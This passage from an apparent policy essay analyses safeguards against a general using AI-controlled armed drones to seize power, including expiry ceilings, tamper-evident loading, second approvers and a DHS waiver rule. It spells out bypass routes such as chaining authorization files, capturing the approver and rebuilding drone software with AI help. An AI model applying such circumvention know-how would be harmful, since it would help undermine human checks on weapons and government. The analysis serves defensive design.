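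Neither reading stops a judge or a committee of Congress from giving the second approval for the drones' renewals, because section 2(c) is about companies and adversaries. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do. He thinks Congress should decide. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing alongside him, welcomes the emphasis on accountable commanders but warns that it works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances.

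The objection to letting private companies hold an off-switch is persuasive, and Ukraine's experience strengthens it. But that objection supports moving the second approval to a public body outside the commander's control, and the memorandum takes the approval away from companies without giving it to such a body.

### A prohibition that one official can waive

When only the executive controls a limit, one of its own officials may be able to waive it. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), a revised AI directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", according to MeriTalk. One of those prohibitions bars officers from relying solely on AI output to arrest or search someone.

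The officer has to coordinate with relevant officials and document his technical and operational reasons for a waiver. The waiver may not break the law, regulations or government-wide policy, so he can't waive a prohibition that merely repeats a law. But the coordination requirement doesn't give any of those officials a veto, and he judges for himself whether his waiver is consistent with the law.

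Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He noted that the AI officer's waivers need no independent review and no notice to Congress or the public, and that they have no expiry date. The general, by contrast, has to renew every 72 hours.

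### Dividing the drones among several people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests ways to spread control over autonomous weapons so that no one person commands enough of them for a coup. In one, a different lower-ranking officer controls each group of weapons, so a general can use a large force only through those officers.

Suppose four colonels each hold the key to ten of the forty drones, and each has an independent 0.2 probability of going along with the plot. The general's chance of success depends on how many drones he needs.

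| Drones the general needs | Colonels who must agree | His chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At least 1 of 4 | 59% |
| 20 | At least 2 of 4 | 18% |
| 30 | At least 3 of 4 | 3% |
| 40 | All 4 | 0.2% |

Ten drones may well be enough to threaten one road, so this division could leave the general with better than even odds. The army would do better to divide the ground as well, so that no colonel's drones can reach the capital without another's. It would also have to stop the general from dismissing a reluctant colonel and giving the key to a successor, so somebody outside his command must issue the keys.

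The Pentagon plans to concentrate its scattered drone efforts under the Autonomous Warfare Command, Vincent reports, and to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The memo doesn't settle whether that officer would also authorize the drones' use or only buy them and train crews. If the new command did issue authorizations, one person chosen by the president would hold the authority that Forethought wants to divide.

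In another version, a large group of weapons acts together only after several people have approved the order, and larger changes of objective need more approvers. Forethought adds that a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. A jammed drone could not receive a veto, so the court would have to sign each renewal as a second approver.

A more speculative proposal would bar fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. The general's drones could not apply that rule to a column of tanks, because they recognise armoured vehicles but not the nationality of their crews. The army could approximate the rule by keeping the roads into the capital outside the geofence, but this would weaken the defence if the enemy got past the beaches. Forethought admits that such a ban could have dangerous edge cases and wants independent teams to explore them before deployment.

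It also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, so that one company with a hidden loyalty can't subvert the whole force. This doesn't stop a general whose key works on every drone, whoever built it. It also weakens any manufacturer as a second approver, since a government that dislikes one company's refusal can turn to the others, as the Pentagon did after its talks with Anthropic collapsed. But replacing weapons that are already in their launch boxes takes much longer than signing a new contract. A manufacturer could therefore still stop a general who has only three days to act by refusing to sign, but not a head of government who has three years to replace the weapons.

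Forethought's hopes for contracts have fared worst. In April 2025 it thought contracts that gave both the government and the company a veto over dangerous deployments were a particularly promising safeguard, because they were relatively easy to introduce. Fourteen months later, NSPM-11 ordered agencies to make sure companies had no such power over fielded systems.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power. But it argues that some can't be removed without other people's cooperation, and that leaders have reason to agree on safeguards early, before they know who will hold power. This favours settling the list of approvers in peacetime and letting different people choose them.

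In the earlier example of a five-member panel, any three members can approve a renewal, and a plotter has a 10 per cent chance of winning over each one. If the plotter is a prime minister who appointed two of the five and can count on both, he needs only one of the other three, and his chance of getting the renewal rises from under 1 per cent to 27 per cent. Requiring four signatures would cut that to about 3 per cent, but a lawful general would then get enough signatures only 74 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent.

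## How much lock-in each separation prevents

How long the approvers must hold out depends on whether the plotter is seizing power, which may take only hours, or trying to keep it, which takes months or years. An expiry time hinders the seizure far less than it hinders his efforts to keep power afterwards.

### Seizing power and keeping it

Counts of coups don't show how many hours each one took. *Seizing Power* (Singh, 2014) covers 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events, including 472 realized coups and 408 attempts. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and another list of coups requires a month. They also exclude leaders who illegally extend their own power, so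 their data don't cover a prime minister who loses a confidence vote and refuses to leave.

Individual cases give a better idea of the timing. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) describes two that predate Singh's data. On 20 July 1944 German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state. Their supporters began deserting them late that afternoon, after the radio announced that Hitler was alive. In February 1936 junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied parts of central Tokyo, and the army turned against them on the third and fourth days, after the emperor ordered the revolt put down. In 1991 Soviet plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days.

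Burkina Faso's coup of 24 January 2022 succeeded, but other officers overthrew the new ruler on 30 September, according to Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022). The table shows how often each group would have had to renew its permission to fire if it had relied on armed drones and started with a fresh file.

| Case | Time to cover | Renewals with 24-hour files | With 72-hour files | With 30-day files |
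|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1944 | Less than a day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | 3 days | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan, 1936 | 4 days | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Powell and Thyne's threshold for success | 7 days | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Burkina Faso, January to September 2022 | 249 days | 248 | 82 | 8 |

A 72-hour file would have outlasted the German plot and run about as long as the Soviet one. But three famous failures are not a representative sample, and successful coups may be quicker. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that the stronger the plotters are, the quicker and less bloody the coup. If he is right, a 72-hour limit is least effective against the plotters who are most likely to succeed.

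Drones may also matter less during a seizure of power than their firepower suggests. In Turkey's failed coup of 2016, the plotters' aircraft attacked targets in Ankara, and Singh reads such violence as a sign of a weak position. But drones would have solved one problem for the Soviet plotters, who, according to Orbach, cancelled an attack on the parliament building because they were almost certain their troops would not obey. A commander whose drones have valid files does not have that worry until the files expire.

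Expiry can constrain a plotter more once he is in office, because he must keep renewing. The officer who took power in Burkina Faso in January 2022 would have needed 82 renewals to keep drones armed until his fall, and any of them could have failed. Other pressures also need time to work. *Electoral Reversals*, a paper on elections after coups, argues that outside powers may be too slow to stop a quick seizure but have ample time to influence the new regime while it consolidates. *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) argues that hostile reactions at home and abroad shorten the life of regimes born in coups.

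Forethought fears that loyal AI would weaken such pressures by giving a new ruler an unusually stable hold on power. If renewals required someone else's consent, the ruler would still depend on another person for them.

A known expiry could also influence the seizure of power itself. World Politics Review describes a coup as precarious until enough people in key positions comply or stay passive. If a colonel knows the drones will stop on Thursday, and knows other colonels know it too, he has a reason to delay joining the plotter until then. But the plotter also has a reason to use the drones before they stop. Nobody has tested which effect would be stronger.

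### A general with 500 drones

Suppose a general has 500 armed drones in launch boxes around a capital, and jamming has cut off their radios. The government dismisses him at noon on Monday, and he refuses to go. He expected this, so that morning his technicians loaded a new file that takes effect at noon. If nothing limits how long a file can stay valid, he has set this one to last a year, and the drones can wait that long.

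Each separation works as in the earlier sections. The ceiling is 72 hours, and each drone enforces it. Tamper-evident loading includes sealed clocks and a recorder outside the commander's command, and the drones require the recorder's receipts. The second approver must sign every renewal but not an operation's first file, which the commander loaded on Monday. She refuses to sign for anyone the government has dismissed.

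| Arrangement | Lock-in time | Route still open | Who must act to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | No limit | A year-long file, then renewal at will | Troops who take the drones by force |
| Ceiling alone | No limit, in steps of 72 hours | Chaining | Technicians who refuse, or police who seize his signing device and any files he has prepared |
| Tamper-evident loading alone | One year | A year-long file, loaded openly | A reader who spots the file and has it withdrawn before the dismissal |
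| Second approver alone | One year | A year-long first file, which she never sees | Troops who take the drones by force |
| Ceiling and tamper-evident loading | 72 hours after the ministry stops his receipts, or no limit if it never does | Chaining in full view | The ministry |
| Ceiling and second approver | 72 hours on the drones' own clocks, or no limit if he stops the clocks | Tampering with the clocks | An inspector from outside his command |
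| Tamper-evident loading and second approver | One year | A year-long first file, loaded openly | A reader who has it withdrawn before the dismissal |
| All three | 72 hours | Capturing the approver or rebuilding the drones | Guards who keep her out of his reach |

The durations follow from the assumptions. Without a ceiling on expiry times, a general who plans ahead can authorize his weapons for a year despite the army's other safeguards, because he never needs a renewal that somebody could refuse. An army could require the approver to sign the first file too, but that would help only if she objected to its length, and he would tell her that the jamming might last all year.

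The last column is less certain because it depends on how people behave under pressure. The evidence on that comes from search warrants, web certificates and nuclear weapons, and none of it involves a general who controls his own armed drones.

With a ceiling and a recorder, the ministry can stop the general almost as well as a second approver can, provided that it acts. If an officer takes 12 hours to spot his next file and the minister takes another 24 to decide, the general can load a last 72-hour file just before the receipts stop, so his lock-in time is 36 + 72 = 108 hours. If his troops occupy the ministry and nobody orders the receipts stopped, his lock-in time has no limit. With a second approver, the permission lapses unless she approves a renewal, so he gains nothing if the ministry is empty.

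The results change for a general who had no plot until the government dismissed him. Suppose he had set his Monday file in good faith to last 90 hours. A second approver alone now holds him to those 90 hours, only 18 more than all three separations together would allow. A recorder alone holds him to the same limit only if the ministry stops his receipts before he can load a year-long file on Monday afternoon. A ceiling alone still lets him chain one file after another.

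The size of the force also limits chaining. Loading takes ten minutes a drone, so a technician who works eight hours a day can load 144 drones in three days, and the general needs four willing technicians to keep all 500 armed on 72-hour files. If he has ten technicians and each refuses with probability 0.8, as in the earlier example, his chance of finding four is about 12 per cent. But his chance of finding at least one is still 89 per cent, and 144 drones are enough to threaten a road. With 24-hour files, one technician could keep only 48 armed.

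### How long the approver must hold out

With all three separations in place, the general's only remaining option is to capture the approver. She has to stay independent until the first expiry after he refuses to go, which here is noon on Thursday. His drones then lose their permission to fire. If he captures her on Wednesday, he can have a new file signed and loaded before the old one runs out, and his lock-in time no longer has a limit.

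The weapons are still undamaged in their launch boxes, and a signature on Friday would make them usable again. The approver's refusal gives the government time, which it must use to take the launch sites or arrest the general. If it does nothing, she has to keep refusing for as long as he remains at large.

A shorter file leaves a plotter less time to capture the approver. Suppose he has a 10 per cent chance of capturing her each day until he succeeds. Over three days his chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, while over 30 days it is about 96 per cent. The 10 per cent is invented, and the daily chance is probably not constant. If she works in the government quarter and his troops take it within hours, he is most likely to capture her on the first day. A 24-hour file would then protect her little better than a 72-hour one, and the army would gain more by moving her than by shortening the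 file.

A government that plans to dismiss a general can choose when to do it. Under the earlier scheme, the drones generate the random numbers for a renewal only twelve hours before expiry, so nobody can renew sooner. If the government dismisses the general thirteen hours before expiry, he can use the drones for thirteen more hours. A general who chooses the moment himself will start just after a renewal and have nearly the full 72 hours.

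### The price of a short file

Shorter files make accidental lapses more likely, even under a lawful general. Suppose the drones' current file is about to run out and they must stay armed for another 30 days. Suppose also that each approval has a 1 per cent chance of failing by accident because a line is down or a messenger is late. With 24-hour files the army needs 30 approvals, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. With 72-hour files it needs ten, and the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent.

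These percentages are calculated from the 1 per cent figure, which is a guess and much lower than the 5 per cent in the siege example. The formula also treats failures as independent, but in a war they tend to cluster, because a line cut by a shell on Tuesday may still be cut on Wednesday. The army would then have fewer separate lapses than the formula predicts, but they would last longer.

With 500 drones, even a brief delay in renewal causes a long interruption. If the approval arrives an hour after expiry, ten technicians still need more than eight hours to load it onto every drone.

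A grace period reduces these accidents but gives a plotter more time. The table assumes a 12-hour grace period in which four out of five late approvals arrive, so only 0.2 per cent of approvals still fail. It also assumes the 10 per cent daily chance of capture.

| File | Approvals in 30 days | Chance of at least one unwanted lapse | Longest lock-in if the approver holds out | Chance that the plotter captures her in that time |
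|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 30 | 26% | 24 hours | 10% |
| 24 hours plus 12 hours' grace | 30 | 6% | 36 hours | 15% |
| 72 hours | 10 | 10% | 72 hours | 27% |
| 72 hours plus 12 hours' grace | 10 | 2% | 84 hours | 31% |
| 10 days | 3 | 3% | 10 days | 65% |
| 30 days | 1 | 1% | 30 days | 96% |

A 12-hour grace period adds half to the lock-in time of a 24-hour file but only a sixth to that of a 72-hour file. Even so, the 24-hour file with grace does better than the 72-hour file without it in every column except the number of approvals. It has fewer unwanted lapses and gives the plotter half as much time.

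This advantage depends on why approvals fail. If most are just late, the 12-hour grace period gives them time to arrive, but if the enemy has cut the line for a week, it only postpones the lapse. The short file with grace has fewer lapses than the plain 72-hour file only if at least two-thirds of the late approvals arrive within the 12 hours.

Files that expire after 24 hours also take three times as much work as 72-hour files. Over 30 days, loading them onto 500 drones takes 2,500 hours instead of about 830, not counting the time to collect the random numbers. The approver must make 30 decisions instead of ten, and people who face too many requests stop reading them. An army with few technicians or a tired approver might reasonably choose 72 hours, while one that has had a recent coup might find the extra staff for 24-hour files.

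Letting any three of five approvers sign would improve every row. Limiting the drones to attacking landing craft during the grace period would make the extra hours less useful to a plotter.

### Coercion, withholding and rebuilt software

The lock-in time leaves out several other ways in which a plotter can use the drones.

An expired drone can still fly low over a ministry, and a human operator can still select a target for it if the link works. The general can also bluff. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, reports that just under half of coup attempts involve deaths, so in most of them the threat of force, or the belief that the matter is settled, is enough. The recorder can show the ministry that no new file arrived on Thursday, but the soldiers in the column have to believe the ministry while the general tells them on the radio that he has renewed the drones' expiry time.

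A commander who has been replaced can also get his way by keeping the drones on the ground. Suppose an enemy fleet is offshore, and he lets every file lapse, posts loyal guards at the launch boxes and refuses to let his successor's technicians in. The lock-in time is zero, because the drones attack nobody for him. But the beaches have lost their main defence, so the government may have to bargain with him. Expiry helps him, since the drones disarm themselves while he waits. An army could reduce this danger by keeping some of its drones at sites that another officer guards.

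The calculation also assumes that the general gives up or loses within days. In a civil war, the general would have months to pressure the approvers and tamper with the drones. According to *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (De Bruin 2016), about a quarter of civil wars begin with splits in the security forces after a failed coup. De Bruin argues that escalation is most likely where several independent state forces stand near the centre of power. That is a reason to choose approvers who don't command troops, since an admiral who refuses to sign may also have marines in the capital.

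With enough time, he could rebuild the drones' software so that they no longer need her signature. In the earlier example this would take a month, far too long to meet a Thursday deadline. But engineers would spend much of that month thinking, and Forethought expects that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day.

If working out a bypass took a day, people would have 48 hours left to install it before noon on Thursday. If the ceiling and the signature check sit in a part that takes two hours to replace, converting all 500 drones would take 1,000 hours of work, or 21 engineers working without a break. Converting forty drones would take only 80 hours, which two engineers could manage in time if they hardly slept. The general would then send the recorder nothing, and the government's column would set out on Thursday afternoon believing that every drone on the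 coast road had expired.
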